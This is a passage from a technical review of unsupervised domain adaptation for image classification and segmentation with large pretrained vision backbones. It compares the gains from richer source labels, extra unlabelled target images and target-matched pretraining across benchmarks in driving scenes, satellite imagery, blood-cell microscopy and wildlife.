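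The choice of source domain made little difference to the final result. On clip art, RCL reached 82.5% starting from art, 82.4% from product pictures and 82.1% from photographs, although source-only accuracy ranged from 40.3% to 45.6%. PDA shows the same pattern, with 73.5%, 73.5% and 73.0%. In both cases, knowledge from web-scale pretraining seems to matter more than the style of the labelled images. It is hard to check whether the pretraining data included pictures much like the test images because, as Chen and colleagues note, the training data of multimodal models is usually inaccessible.

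Self-training can still reinforce its own errors when the labels come from another model. *Vision-Language-Guided Pseudo-Labels for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation for Waste Sorting* (2026) names this confirmation bias as the main way learning from pseudo-labels fails. RCL reduces the risk by starting with labels on which three models agree, but all three can be wrong, and later stages rely on the classifier's own confident predictions. The test sets also consist of everyday objects with familiar names, which favours labelling models trained on web text.

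*TRUST* (2025) uses language differently, through captions of the target images. A text model predicts each image's class from its caption, and an image model learns from these predictions, giving less weight to unreliable ones. This avoids relying on an image model to label images in an unfamiliar style, but it requires captions for the target images.

RCL's clearest advantage over its three multimodal labellers is speed. Its adapted ResNet-50 takes about 5 milliseconds per image, while each labeller takes between 1.9 and 2.9 seconds. The small classifier's backbone hardly affects accuracy. On Office-Home, ResNet-18 reached 89.6%, ResNet-50 90.0% and ViT-B/32 90.2%. When a classifier has to process many images with little compute, adaptation can therefore transfer much of the benefit of strong pretraining to a network that lacks it.

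## Do more varied labels or more unlabelled images change the answer?

More varied labels can shrink the gain from adaptation almost to nothing, while more unlabelled images have usually changed it little. The most direct evidence comes from a study of driving scenes, *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025), which varied the source and target images but kept the same strong backbone, the large version of DINOv2 (DINOv2-L).

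### Labelling pixels instead of pictures

Their task is semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as road, person or bicycle to every pixel. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For a single class,

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels correctly given that class, $FP$ those wrongly given it and $FN$ those of the class that the model missed. If 100 pixels show bicycles, and the model finds 90 of them but also calls 10 other pixels bicycle, the IoU is 90/110, or 82%. The mIoU is the average over all classes, so trains count as much as roads.

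A single rare class can therefore move the score noticeably. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained DINOv2-L in several ways, and the IoU for trains was 35.0 with one and 71.1 with another. With 19 classes, that difference alone changes the mIoU by 1.9 points. Englert and colleagues give one score per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a point or less in their results mean little.

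Segmentation results are only indirect evidence about classification. One street photograph contains many objects and about two million pixels, so a few thousand unlabelled photographs provide far more to learn from than the same number of pictures of single objects. Street scenes also share a layout, which helps a model infer an unclear region from its surroundings. Computer graphics provide exact pixel labels automatically, so extra source labels take less work to produce than they would for photographs. Kalluri and colleagues likewise warn that their findings on classification may not hold for segmentation.

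### How the model adapts

The adaptation method is VFM-UDA++, which Englert and Dubbelman (2025), in *VFM-UDA++*, built around DINOv2. It is a form of self-training with a student and a teacher, and combines five elements:

1. The student learns from labelled source images in the ordinary way.
2. The teacher, a running average of the student as in the method of French and colleagues, labels the pixels of an unlabelled target photograph. Because of the averaging, one bad training step hardly affects the labels.
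3. The student learns these pseudo-labels from an altered version of the photograph, with pieces of source images pasted in. The loss is multiplied by $q$, the share of pixels on which the teacher is more than 96.8% confident.
4. The student also has to predict the teacher's labels with 70% of the photograph hidden, which forces it to use context. This loss is multiplied by $q$ too.
5. A penalty grows as the student's features move away from those of the original pretrained backbone.

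The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{source}}+q\,(\lambda_T L_{\text{target}}+\lambda_M L_{\text{masked}})+\lambda_F L_{\text{features}},$$

where the constants $\lambda$ set the weight of each part.

The penalty limits the damage that Kumar and colleagues found fine-tuning can do to good features. Part of the penalty needs no target images, so an adapted model could beat source-only training partly because the penalty preserves these features. This probably explains only a small part of the gain, since adding the penalty with the smaller DINOv2-B raised the adapted score only from 78.1 to 79.1. An older penalty designed for ImageNet backbones lowered the score to 74.0.

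### One labelled source or several

The target is Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from European cities in fair weather. Adaptation uses its 2,975 training photographs without their labels. Englert and colleagues also tested every model on WildDash2, a more varied collection that none of the models had trained on. GTA5, Synthia, UrbanSyn and SynScapes contain computer-generated street scenes, while BDD, Vistas and ACDC contain real photographs. The differences below are calculated from the scores, because some of the printed differences don't match them.

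| Labelled source | Cityscapes, source-only | Adapted | Difference | WildDash2, source-only → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 | 65.5 → 69.0 |
| GTA5, Synthia, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 | 67.3 → 70.7 |
| GTA5, Synthia, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 | 67.2 → 70.0 |
| BDD | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 | 67.9 → 70.4 |
| BDD, Vistas, ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 | 73.9 → 74.7 |

Adding Synthia and UrbanSyn to GTA5 raised the source-only score to 79.7, almost the same as adaptation achieved from GTA5 alone. Combining the extra datasets with adaptation raised it only to 81.5, so the added labels and adaptation mostly fixed the same mistakes.

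A higher baseline leaves less room for improvement, but this explains only part of the decline. The oracle, which is the same network trained on all the Cityscapes labels, scored 85.0. Adaptation closed 61% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle when GTA5 was the only source, but only 34% when there were three synthetic sources.

With three synthetic sources, adaptation to Cityscapes improved results by 3.4 points on WildDash2 and 1.8 points on Cityscapes itself. The model may therefore have learned more from the unlabelled photographs about real images in general than about the cities in Cityscapes. That would also explain why adaptation gave no improvement on Cityscapes when the source labels came from three varied collections of real photographs.

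*Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Englert, Piva and colleagues, 2024) had already reported only a marginal improvement from adapting DINOv2-L from Cityscapes to Vistas with a forerunner of the same method. The 2025 results show that the variety of the real source images also matters, since adaptation from BDD alone still gained 2.6 points.

Differences in labelling may also limit the scores of models trained on real sources. Englert and Dubbelman show that Cityscapes annotators sometimes labelled a whole fence and sometimes only its bars, and missed a few people, poles and traffic signs. A model trained on the labels of other real collections reached 83.0, two points below the oracle. Englert and Dubbelman suspect that inconsistent labels cause part of this gap. A model can't learn from unlabelled images which convention the annotators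 followed.

A few target labels can change the answer. Englert and colleagues continued training on 186 labelled Cityscapes images, a sixteenth of the training set. After three synthetic sources, the source-only model reached 83.0 and the adapted one reached 85.1, the same as a model given all the Cityscapes labels in this second stage. After three real sources, the scores were 83.5 and 84.7. The adapted models also kept learning from unlabelled Cityscapes photographs in this stage, and the same method reached 83.5 from the 186 labels with no source data. Much of their success therefore comes from ordinary semi-supervised learning on the target data.

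### Adaptation as insurance against a poor source

Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the source-only score by 3.8 points but the adapted score by only 0.7. The unlabelled photographs made the result depend less on the choice of synthetic dataset. This is useful because a developer without target labels cannot reliably compare the two datasets in advance.

UrbanSyn was a better addition than SynScapes, even though it has only 7,539 images and SynScapes has about 25,000. Variety and realism can matter more than the number of images. Combining collections can also help, even when each is weak on its own. Englert and Dubbelman tested a weaker configuration in which source-only training reached 46.4 with Synthia, 59.2 with GTA5 and 59.7 with SynScapes, but 72.2 with all three.

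Adaptation has been shown to protect against a poor source in one substitution, in which GTA5 and Synthia stayed in the training set. It protects less when the poor source is the only one. In *MC-PanDA++*, Martinović, Šarić and colleagues (2026) studied panoptic segmentation, where the model must also separate individual objects, such as one parked car from the next. Panoptic quality combines how many objects and regions the model finds with how closely it outlines them. After adaptation to Cityscapes, a model trained on Synthia scored 48.5 on this measure and one trained on UrbanSyn scored 59.8 on the same 16 classes, a gap of 11 points even though Synthia has more images.

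### The same trade-off with other backbones

Wei and colleagues tested other backbones, so their results can help show whether richer labels replace adaptation there too. Their source-only method, Rein-G, freezes the backbone and trains a small component that adjusts its features. Their adaptation method, Rein-A, continues training from Rein-G with pseudo-labels on target photographs. The table shows mIoU on Cityscapes. EVA02 was pretrained on images with text and on filling in hidden parts of pictures, Radio was trained to imitate several other web-scale models, and InternVL is the image part of a large vision-language model.

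| Backbone | GTA5, source-only | GTA5, adapted | Three synthetic sources, source-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 62.4 | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| EVA02, large | 67.8 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| DINOv2, large | 70.7 | 76.9 | 78.5 |
| DINOv2, giant | 71.9 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| Radio, giant | 71.9 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| InternVL, 6 billion weights | 71.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Mean | 69.3 | 76.3 | 76.6 |

Adding two labelled sources raised scores about as much as adaptation did on average. Adaptation was a point ahead with CLIP and EVA02, and the additional labels were up to two points ahead with DINOv2. Englert and colleagues got a source-only score of 79.7 with the same three sources, so two different ways of training lead to the same conclusion.

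With GTA5 as the only source, adaptation still raised scores by 5 to 10 points on every backbone, including the one with 6 billion weights. But besides the target photographs, Rein-A uses outlines from SAM2, a separate model pretrained to cut images into objects. Without the part of the method that uses SAM2, the DINOv2-L score fell from 76.9 to 71.8, barely above source-only training. Removing the training on mixed source and target images lowered it by almost the same amount, so the gain depended on both.

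### More unlabelled images

Englert and colleagues found little sign that adaptation keeps improving with more unlabelled photographs, which are easy to collect for anyone who operates cameras. Adding further photographs from Cityscapes itself changed the adapted score by −0.3 with GTA5 as the source and not at all with three synthetic sources. They then added four other collections of real photographs to the target set, which by Englert and Dubbelman's count takes it from 2,975 images to 41,356.

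| Labelled source | Cityscapes photographs only | Five collections |
|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| GTA5, Synthia, UrbanSyn | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| GTA5, Synthia, SynScapes | 80.8 | 82.2 |

Using fourteen times as many unlabelled images made a clear difference only in the last row, where it added 1.4 points. Englert and colleagues conclude that more target data has no significant effect, which fairly summarises the first two rows. The last row suggests that varied target images can help when the model still has something to learn after training on the labelled sources, but this is one result from a single run, and the other two rows show no clear gain.

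The table also qualifies Englert and Dubbelman's claim that their method keeps improving with more data. They cite a rise from 79.8 to 82.2, but that comparison changes both the labelled source and the unlabelled target. Separately, the extra source collections added 1.0 point and the extra target photographs added 0.5.

More varied target images can hurt performance on the original target if the labelled images don't become more varied too. In the weaker configuration, widening the target from Cityscapes to all five collections lowered the Cityscapes score from 77.1 to 73.4 with GTA5 as the source, but only from 79.3 to 78.6 with three sources. The score on WildDash2, which covers many kinds of street, rose in both cases.

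Kalluri and colleagues tested the effect of more unlabelled images on image classification in 2024. They gave each adaptation method 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of the target images and averaged the results of three runs. They kept class frequencies the same in every subset, which required target labels for choosing the images but not for training.

On DomainNet's shift from photographs to clip art, every method came within 1% of its full-set accuracy using a quarter of the unlabelled images. From paintings to photographs, accuracy levelled off at 10 to 15% of the images. PMTrans with a transformer backbone needed only 10%. On photographs of places, extra unlabelled images rarely helped and sometimes reduced accuracy. Choosing images at random, without balancing the classes, gave similar results.

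On the shift from photographs to clip art, adding labelled photographs improved accuracy far more than adding unlabelled clip art, even though the photographs were in a different style. Using all the labelled photographs instead of half raised accuracy on clip art by about 9% on average and by up to 10%, while doubling the unlabelled clip art raised it by less than 0.5% on average.

### Why accuracy levels off

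Kalluri and colleagues suspect that the training objective limits how much these methods gain from more unlabelled images. Adversarial methods such as DANN and CDAN learn from the target images only through a domain classifier, which has the easy task of distinguishing photographs from clip art. It can do this without recognizing that a particular drawing shows an unusual kind of chair. The classifier's accuracy stopped rising once about 25% of the target images were used, so adding more clip art presumably gave the backbone little new training signal.

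This explanation is plausible for adversarial methods but incomplete. The two curves flatten at a similar point, which doesn't prove that one causes the other. Accuracy also levelled off for methods without a domain classifier, including minimum class confusion and pseudo-label methods. Kalluri and colleagues suggest that these methods have similar limitations, but tested the explanation only for domain classification.

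The training schedule may contribute. Kalluri and colleagues trained for 75,000 steps on DomainNet and did not retune the methods for different amounts of data, while VFM-UDA++ always trains for 40,000 steps. With a fixed number of steps, the model trains on each image in a larger collection less often, so some of the benefit of the extra images may appear only with longer training.

The evidence of levelling-off also comes from particular uses of unlabelled images. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, target images helped both in contrastive pretraining and in later self-training. A training objective that uses the content of every image, not only its style or most likely class, might benefit more from a large collection. The theoretical bound allows for either outcome.

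### What the choice of backbone still changes

Backbones adapted with the same target images still perform differently. Englert and Dubbelman adapted several backbones of similar size from three synthetic sources to the five real collections. Those pretrained on labelled ImageNet scored between 72.5 and 75.1 on Cityscapes, an image-text version of EVA02 scored 76.8, and DINOv2 scored 79.1.

Model size mattered less. When GTA5 was the only source, adapted DINOv2 scored 76.6 with 27 million weights and 79.8 with 334 million. The small adapted model beat the large source-only model trained on GTA5 alone, which scored 71.8, by almost 5 points. But it scored 3 points below the large source-only model trained on GTA5, Synthia and UrbanSyn.

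Martinović and colleagues compared newer backbones for panoptic segmentation, training each only on source images with identical settings and testing it on four domain shifts. DINOv2-B gave the strongest and most consistent results, ahead of the newer DINOv3-B. The image-text model SigLIP2 ranked in the middle, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, was weakest. DINOv3 might do better with settings tuned for it, but a newer backbone is evidently not always a better starting point.

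They then adapted two sizes of DINOv2. Each cell below shows panoptic quality before and after adaptation. ACDC and MUSES contain street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

| Source → target | DINOv2-B | DINOv2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Synthia → Vistas | 33.7 → 44.8 | 37.9 → 47.6 |
| UrbanSyn → Cityscapes | 48.3 → 57.2 | 51.1 → 59.1 |
| UrbanSyn → Vistas | 42.1 → 49.5 | 45.2 → 52.7 |
| Cityscapes → ACDC | 48.7 → 56.3 | 52.3 → 60.1 |
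| Cityscapes → MUSES | 42.0 → 52.4 | 46.4 → 55.6 |

The larger backbone raised the source-only score by 3.6 points on average. Adaptation added 9.1 points to the smaller backbone and 8.4 to the larger one, so it helped much more than increasing the backbone's size. All five shifts use a single labelled source, and Englert and colleagues also found gains in that condition. The table doesn't show how much of the gain from adaptation would remain with several sources.

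Even with one source dataset, the gain from adaptation depends on how the source-only model is trained. On ACDC, Wei and colleagues list an mIoU of 77.6 for Rein-G, trained on Cityscapes without adaptation, and 78.4 for their best adapted model. Their task and metric differ from those of Martinović and colleagues, but the treatment of the backbone also differs, because Rein-G keeps it frozen. A source-only method that preserves the pretrained features may leave less performance for adaptation to recover.

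Self-training sometimes failed even with a strong backbone. With DINOv2-B, the plain student-and-teacher method lowered the score on ACDC from 48.7 to 43.3, as the model predicted more and more objects that weren't there. From Synthia to Vistas, the method didn't improve the score, although it had added 7 points with an older backbone, Swin-B. Martinović and colleagues prevented this by measuring the teacher's confidence separately for each object or region, instead of once for the whole image as VFM-UDA++ does, and by ignoring pixels where that confidence was low. These changes raised the ACDC score to 55.5.

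Better pretraining did simplify the procedure. Their earlier method trained on the source alone, then kept the teacher fixed for a while before normal adaptation began. With DINOv2, they could drop both stages without losing accuracy, but preliminary attempts to do so with Swin-B failed.

Some errors remained even with the stronger backbone and adaptation because they came from the source labels. Synthia's labels exclude road markings from the road class, and models adapted from it did the same on real streets. UrbanSyn has no sea and no boats, so on coastal photographs the adapted model labelled the water as road and the boats as cars.

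## Does it help if the pretraining images resemble the target?

Pretraining on images that resemble the target can add as many points as a good adaptation method, but the benefit also depends on the labels and the training recipe. Models pretrained for one field, such as satellite imagery or blood cells, are sometimes worse than general ones. Matched pretraining also doesn't make adaptation redundant. In the one controlled experiment that varied both pretraining and adaptation, their gains partly overlapped on birds, while on everyday objects each made the other more effective.

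### Three collections of a million images

For this part of UDA-Bench, Kalluri and colleagues pretrained three ResNet-50 backbones in the same way, each on one million labelled images from a different dataset: ImageNet (mostly objects), Places-205 (scenes) and iNaturalist (species). The backbones therefore differ only in the images and labels they learned from. The team also removed every Places-205 image that occurs in GeoPlaces and every iNaturalist species that occurs in CUB, so a gain on birds can't come from labelled pictures of the same species.

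The table shows target accuracy with source-only training before the arrow and with MemSAC after it. MemSAC is an adaptation method that draws target images towards similar source images held in a memory. The gains in brackets come from the unrounded scores.

| Pretraining images | DomainNet, photographs to clip art | CUB, bird photographs to drawings | GeoPlaces, United States to Asia (source-only) |
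|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.5 → 50.8 (+9.3) | 50.2 → 62.9 (+12.7) | 34.6 |
| Places-205 | 35.1 → 41.9 (+6.8) | 40.8 → 54.2 (+13.4) | 42.0 |
| iNaturalist | 33.8 → 38.7 (+4.9) | 58.8 → 67.3 (+8.6) | 31.5 |

Pretraining on images that resembled the target gave the best source-only result on all three shifts. Switching from ImageNet to iNaturalist added 8.6 points on bird drawings, and switching to Places-205 added 7.4 on Asian scenes. The bird classifier pretrained on scenes, a poor match, scored 18 points lower than the one pretrained on species.

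The ImageNet backbone in this experiment was slightly weak. In their comparison of architectures, Kalluri and colleagues used a public ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet that reached 52.6% on the drawings, and replacing it with the iNaturalist network would gain about 6 points instead of 8.6. They also judged how well the pretraining images matched the test images by the general kind of picture, not by comparing them one by one.

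### Does matched pretraining replace adaptation?

On birds, pretraining on images that resemble the target helps, and it replaces part of the gain from adaptation. Over a baseline pretrained on ImageNet and trained only on source data, iNaturalist pretraining alone adds 8.6 points and the adaptation method MemSAC alone adds 12.7. Together they add 17.1 points, less than the 21.3 they would add if they corrected different mistakes.

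How the 17.1 points divide between MemSAC and the change of pretraining depends on which is applied first. If MemSAC is applied first, it accounts for 12.7 points and the change of pretraining for 4.4. If the change of pretraining is applied first, each accounts for 8.6. Kalluri and colleagues attribute 12 points to the backbone and 5 to adaptation, which fits neither order. They seem to have swapped the two figures and so understated adaptation's contribution.

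The share of error removed also falls, though less steeply. MemSAC removes 26% of the error after ImageNet pretraining and 21% after iNaturalist. The other three methods tested (ToAlign, MDD and DALN) also remove a smaller share after iNaturalist. These four results are weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be, because they all use the same two source-only scores. The test set contains only a tenth of the drawings, probably a few hundred pictures, so either score could well be off by two or three points.

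On DomainNet the relation is reversed, and adaptation helps more when the pretraining images resemble the target. MemSAC adds 9.3 points after pretraining on ImageNet, the best match for everyday objects, and 4.9 after iNaturalist. It removes 16% of the error in the first case and 7% in the second. All four methods gained most after ImageNet, and MDD went from a gain of 0.9 points with well-matched pretraining to a loss of 1.5 with a poor match. A higher source-only score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain from adaptation.

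One possible explanation is that adaptation needs reasonable features to start from, as Garg and colleagues argued for self-training. If a backbone pretrained on species confuses lamps with vases, drawing similar images together will often join images of different objects. But the same reasoning predicts a small gain on birds after pretraining on scenes, and MemSAC's gain there was the largest of the three. In this experiment, the match between pretraining and target images changed how much adaptation added, but not in a consistent direction.

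On GeoPlaces the two remedies could not be combined at all, since every adaptation method lowered accuracy with every backbone.

### Matching images without matching labels

The advantage of iNaturalist on birds disappeared when Kalluri and colleagues repeated the experiment with label-free pretraining, using two contrastive methods, SwAV and MoCo-v3, as well as MAE. The table shows accuracy on bird drawings.

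| Pretraining method | ImageNet, source-only | iNaturalist, source-only | Lead of ImageNet | Lead after MemSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | 50.2 | 58.8 | −8.6 | −4.4 |
| SwAV, ResNet-50 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-S | 40.7 | 40.0 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 52.3 | 49.4 | 2.9 | 4.6 |

When pretraining used no labels, ImageNet gave slightly better results on birds than a collection of species photographs before adaptation, and clearly better results after it. Kalluri and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's wider range of subjects. That can't be the whole explanation, because Places-205, which contains only scenes, beat ImageNet on Asian scenes with all three self-supervised methods, by 2.3 to 6.5 points.

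The labels probably explain more of the difference. Telling 200 bird species apart depends on details such as the colour of a wing bar. Training on species labels makes the backbone keep those details, whereas a self-supervised method can succeed at its own task without them. With the same ResNet-50, labels raised accuracy on drawings by 19 points over SwAV when the pretraining images came from ImageNet, and by 29 when they came from iNaturalist. On scenes, SwAV pretrained on Places-205 reached 42.3%, compared with 42.0% for supervised pretraining. Kalluri and colleagues' general statement that supervised pretraining transfers much better therefore holds here for birds but not for scenes.

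Recognizing species doesn't always require labeled pretraining data either. Using public ResNet-50 checkpoints, Kim and colleagues found that supervised pretraining beat SwAV by only 3 points on bird paintings. With small transformers, the supervised DeiT-S reached 58.0% and a self-supervised ViT-S reached 57.9%. Their self-supervised checkpoints may have been trained for much longer than those in UDA-Bench, so some of the large gap in UDA-Bench may reflect unfinished pretraining.

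### Larger collections help some targets more than others

Kim and colleagues compared existing backbones pretrained on larger datasets, and the type of label seems to matter here too. Moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-22K raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on bird paintings by 19.8 points, far more than the gain on DomainNet. ImageNet-22K has 22 times as many classes, so its animal labels can be more specific. Some of the gain may also come from species that appear in both ImageNet-22K and CUB, an overlap that Kalluri and colleagues ruled out in their experiment.

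Pretraining on JFT-300M helped less on birds than pretraining on ImageNet-22K, even though JFT-300M has about 300 million images, some twenty times as many. The JFT-300M backbone, an EfficientNet-B7, was trained by self-training with pseudo-labels from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Kim and colleagues suggest that this limited number of classes limited the backbone's performance. On Office-Home, where the everyday objects require less fine distinctions than birds do, JFT-300M helped about as much as ImageNet-22K.

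Image-text pretraining showed the opposite pattern. Kim and colleagues tested ALBEF, which was pretrained on ImageNet-1K and several collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. ALBEF seriously reduced accuracy on birds, but it was the best backbone they tested on DomainNet, even though its image encoder was only a ViT-B. With source-only training on photographs, it averaged 50.3%, compared with 45.3% for ConvNeXt-XL. Its lead was 5.9 points on clip art, 6.7 on sketches and 7.6 on infographics, but only 3.1 on paintings.

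Web pictures with captions may include more clip art and infographics than ImageNet does. But Kim and colleagues also initialised ALBEF's classification layer from the class names, an advantage the other backbones lacked. The architectures also differ in most of these comparisons, because they could only use checkpoints that others had published. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of the images, though they do show that no one collection is best for every target.

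### Backbones built for satellite images

Satellite imagery is a better test because several research groups have applied a known pretraining method to satellite images. Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026), in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, compared five of the resulting backbones with general versions that have the same architecture and training objective. They froze each backbone and trained a linear probe on a tenth of a test set's labelled images. Among the test sets, EuroSAT shows land cover at 10 metres per pixel, and RESISC45 shows 45 kinds of scene at 20 centimetres to 30 metres per pixel.

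| General → satellite version | EuroSAT | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|
| DINO → SatDINO | 96.2 → 96.4 | 89.0 → 90.7 |
| CLIP → RemoteCLIP | 93.5 → 94.9 | 91.3 → 93.0 |
| MAE → Scale-MAE | 94.9 → 95.7 | 84.3 → 86.2 |
| MAE → SatMAE | 94.9 → 93.7 | 84.3 → 77.8 |
| DINOv3 → DINOv3-SAT | 95.9 → 94.3 | 92.1 → 79.7 |

Three satellite versions were better than their general counterparts and two were worse. SatMAE lost 6.5 points on RESISC45 and Scale-MAE gained 1.9, although both learned from the same satellite images with the same basic method. The most visible difference between them is that Scale-MAE accounts for how much ground a pixel covers. On RESISC45, the general DINOv3 beat every satellite backbone except RemoteCLIP.

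The choice matters most when labels are scarce. On UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs, DINOv3-SAT trailed the general DINOv3 by 46 points with one labelled image per class and by 8 points with half the images labelled. Part of this gap comes from which features the probe uses. With a tenth of the labels, averaging the features of all image patches instead of using the single summary vector raised DINOv3-SAT from 72.7% to 84.9%, but it still trailed by more than 10 points.

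DINOv3-SAT's largest losses on RESISC45 were on basketball courts, palaces and tennis courts, 33 to 35 points each. Its scores on forests, deserts and lakes changed much less. Its pretraining images were all at 0.6 metres per pixel, so tennis courts were nearly the same size in all of them. Agrawal and colleagues think this narrow range of scales may explain the losses, but they haven't tested it.

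*DINOv3* reaches a milder conclusion from 7-billion-weight versions of its two models. It reports that the web model scored higher on five of six satellite classification tasks, but the mean scores were close, at 81.6% and 81.1%. The exception was identifying the causes of deforestation, where the satellite model led by 4.4 points. The satellite model was also better at estimating tree height, including at test sites outside the training area. The web model had more than three times as many pretraining images, so its narrow lead in classification may be due as much to the number of images as to their variety.

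### A matched backbone can be more fragile

These satellite classification tests mostly draw training and test images from the same collection. Adaptation is for cases where the two differ, and in those cases a backbone pretrained on images like the target's can lose its advantage. In *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?*, Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on satellite images with iBOT, a self-supervised method, and compared it with an iBOT model pretrained on ImageNet. They trained linear probes on sharp images and tested them on images with reduced resolution, as when the labeled images come from an expensive satellite and the classifier has to work on images from a cheaper one.

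| Resolution of test images | RESISC45, ImageNet | RESISC45, satellite | UC Merced, ImageNet | UC Merced, satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 91.7 | 94.6 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| Half | 89.3 | 92.2 | 97.9 | 99.2 |
| Quarter | 74.3 | 66.5 | 91.8 | 75.7 |
| Eighth | 40.2 | 25.1 | 61.4 | 31.3 |

Satellite pretraining was ahead by 3 points on sharp RESISC45 images but behind by 15 on the blurriest. Choosing the backbone by its accuracy on labelled source images would therefore have meant picking the worse one for the target. When Vanyan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on RESISC45, the two kinds of pretraining gave almost identical results at every resolution, with accuracy falling to about 18% for both on the blurriest images.

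A simple change to fine-tuning on the source images helped far more than the choice of pretraining. Vanyan and colleagues shrank some of the labelled images and enlarged them again during fine-tuning to imitate the lower resolution of the target images. On UC Merced at an eighth of the original resolution, this raised the satellite backbones' accuracy from 39–46% to 92–96%. The method is much like the targeted augmentations of Qu and Xie, and it requires knowing that the target images will be blurrier but not having any of them.

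*Rethinking Electro-Optical Vision Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Retrieval* (2026) found the same fragility in a different task, searching a collection for similar images. Backbones pretrained on satellite images often did much worse when the scenes changed, while general backbones transferred more consistently.

### Blood cells, tissue and wildlife

Images from different medical laboratories provide real domain shifts rather than simulated ones. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 frozen backbones on images of white blood cells. They trained linear probes on one collection, Acevedo, and tested them on three others with different microscopes and preparation. The table shows macro F1 for five of the backbones. The DinoBloom models and RedDino were pretrained on blood-cell images, and the other two on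 general images.

| Backbone | Acevedo (source) | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | 99.4 | 54.4 | 70.4 | 45.0 |
| DinoBloom-S | 99.5 | 61.3 | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| DinoBloom-L | 99.7 | 64.8 | 55.2 | 38.5 |
| DINOv2-B | 99.1 | 59.5 | 65.0 | 44.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.0 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 30.4 |

Blood-cell backbones came first on all three targets, with RedDino first on Raabin and MLL23 and a different one first on Matek. RedDino's developers built it for red blood cells, but the task was to classify white ones. DinoBloom-L had the best source score, and its pretraining had included images from all three target collections, yet it came tenth on MLL23. Part of this poor result comes from the smaller images that the comparison used for every backbone, since DinoBloom-L ranked in the middle at its usual resolution. DINOv2-B, which had no special training, was close to the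 best on Raabin and third on MLL23. The source scores were all 98 or above and barely predicted how the backbones would rank on the targets.

Adaptation still improved results after matched pretraining in this study. The simplest adaptation rescales the target features by their own average and spread. This helped when the cell types were about equally common, but it lowered macro F1 by about 7 points with a realistic blood count, dominated by neutrophils. Sharma and Tapadiva then used the probe's predictions to give each cell type equal weight in the average. That version raised the mean score in all 18 combinations of target and class frequencies, by 5.9 points overall, and every backbone gained on average. Most of the remaining individual losses occurred with DinoBloom and very uneven classes.

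In pathology, general pretraining seems to have clearer limits. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, found that DINOv3 outperformed some medical backbones on several tasks, but that its features degraded on tissue slides, electron microscopy and PET scans. But a specialist backbone for tissue doesn't remove the shift between hospitals. *HERO* (2026) presents a pathology backbone trained on about 575,000 slides. It cites measurements showing that current pathology backbones still produce features that cluster by medical centre and predictions that change with scanner and stain.

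An image's resemblance to web photographs isn't a reliable guide either. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) found that DINOv3 was the best starting point for fine-tuning on colour images of products, but supervised ImageNet pretraining was better for finding defects in X-rays. Neither backbone was made for X-rays, so a closer match can't explain the difference.

For wildlife, species names again make specialist pretraining worthwhile. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) continued CLIP's training on pictures with taxonomic names and reports a 30.1% improvement over the original CLIP in species classification. On camera-trap images, it improved on the first BioCLIP by more than 20% without training on the task. On five biological tasks other than naming species, the first BioCLIP barely beat the general-purpose DINOv2, averaging 49.0 against 47.3, and DINOv2 scored higher on three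 of them. *WildIng* (2026) notes that models made for camera traps still perform poorly in regions they were not trained on.

### Continuing pretraining on the target's own images

If a field has no good specialist backbone, researchers can continue pretraining a general one on unlabelled target images. *Unsupervised Parameter Efficient Source-free Post-pretraining* (Jha, Tuytelaars and Asano, 2025) does this with a method called UpStep. UpStep trains small added components to assign two altered copies of an image to the same cluster, and penalises features that become too alike. It then joins the new features to the original ones so that the classifier can still use what the backbone learned in general pretraining.

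| DINOv2, accuracy | Before | After UpStep | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 92.0 | 97.1 | 63% |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 93.5 | 3% |
| SUN397, scenes | 70.2 | 71.6 | 5% |
| Flowers102 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 17% |

The gain was by far the largest on EuroSAT's satellite images, which are probably the least like DINOv2's pretraining data. A low starting point doesn't explain this, because pets started at almost the same level and scenes started much lower. Having few unlabelled images might explain the small gain on pets, for which Jha and colleagues list only 200, but not the small gain on scenes, which had almost 20,000.

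They classified each test image by its nearest labelled neighbours from the same collection, so these gains reflect better features, not better transfer from a labelled source to an unlabelled target. The training resembles the contrastive stage that Garg and colleagues ran before self-training, except that it starts from a strong pretrained backbone instead of random weights. Self-training added to the gain in Garg and colleagues' experiments, but these results don't show whether it would do so here.

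## Is web-scale robustness generalisation or prior exposure?

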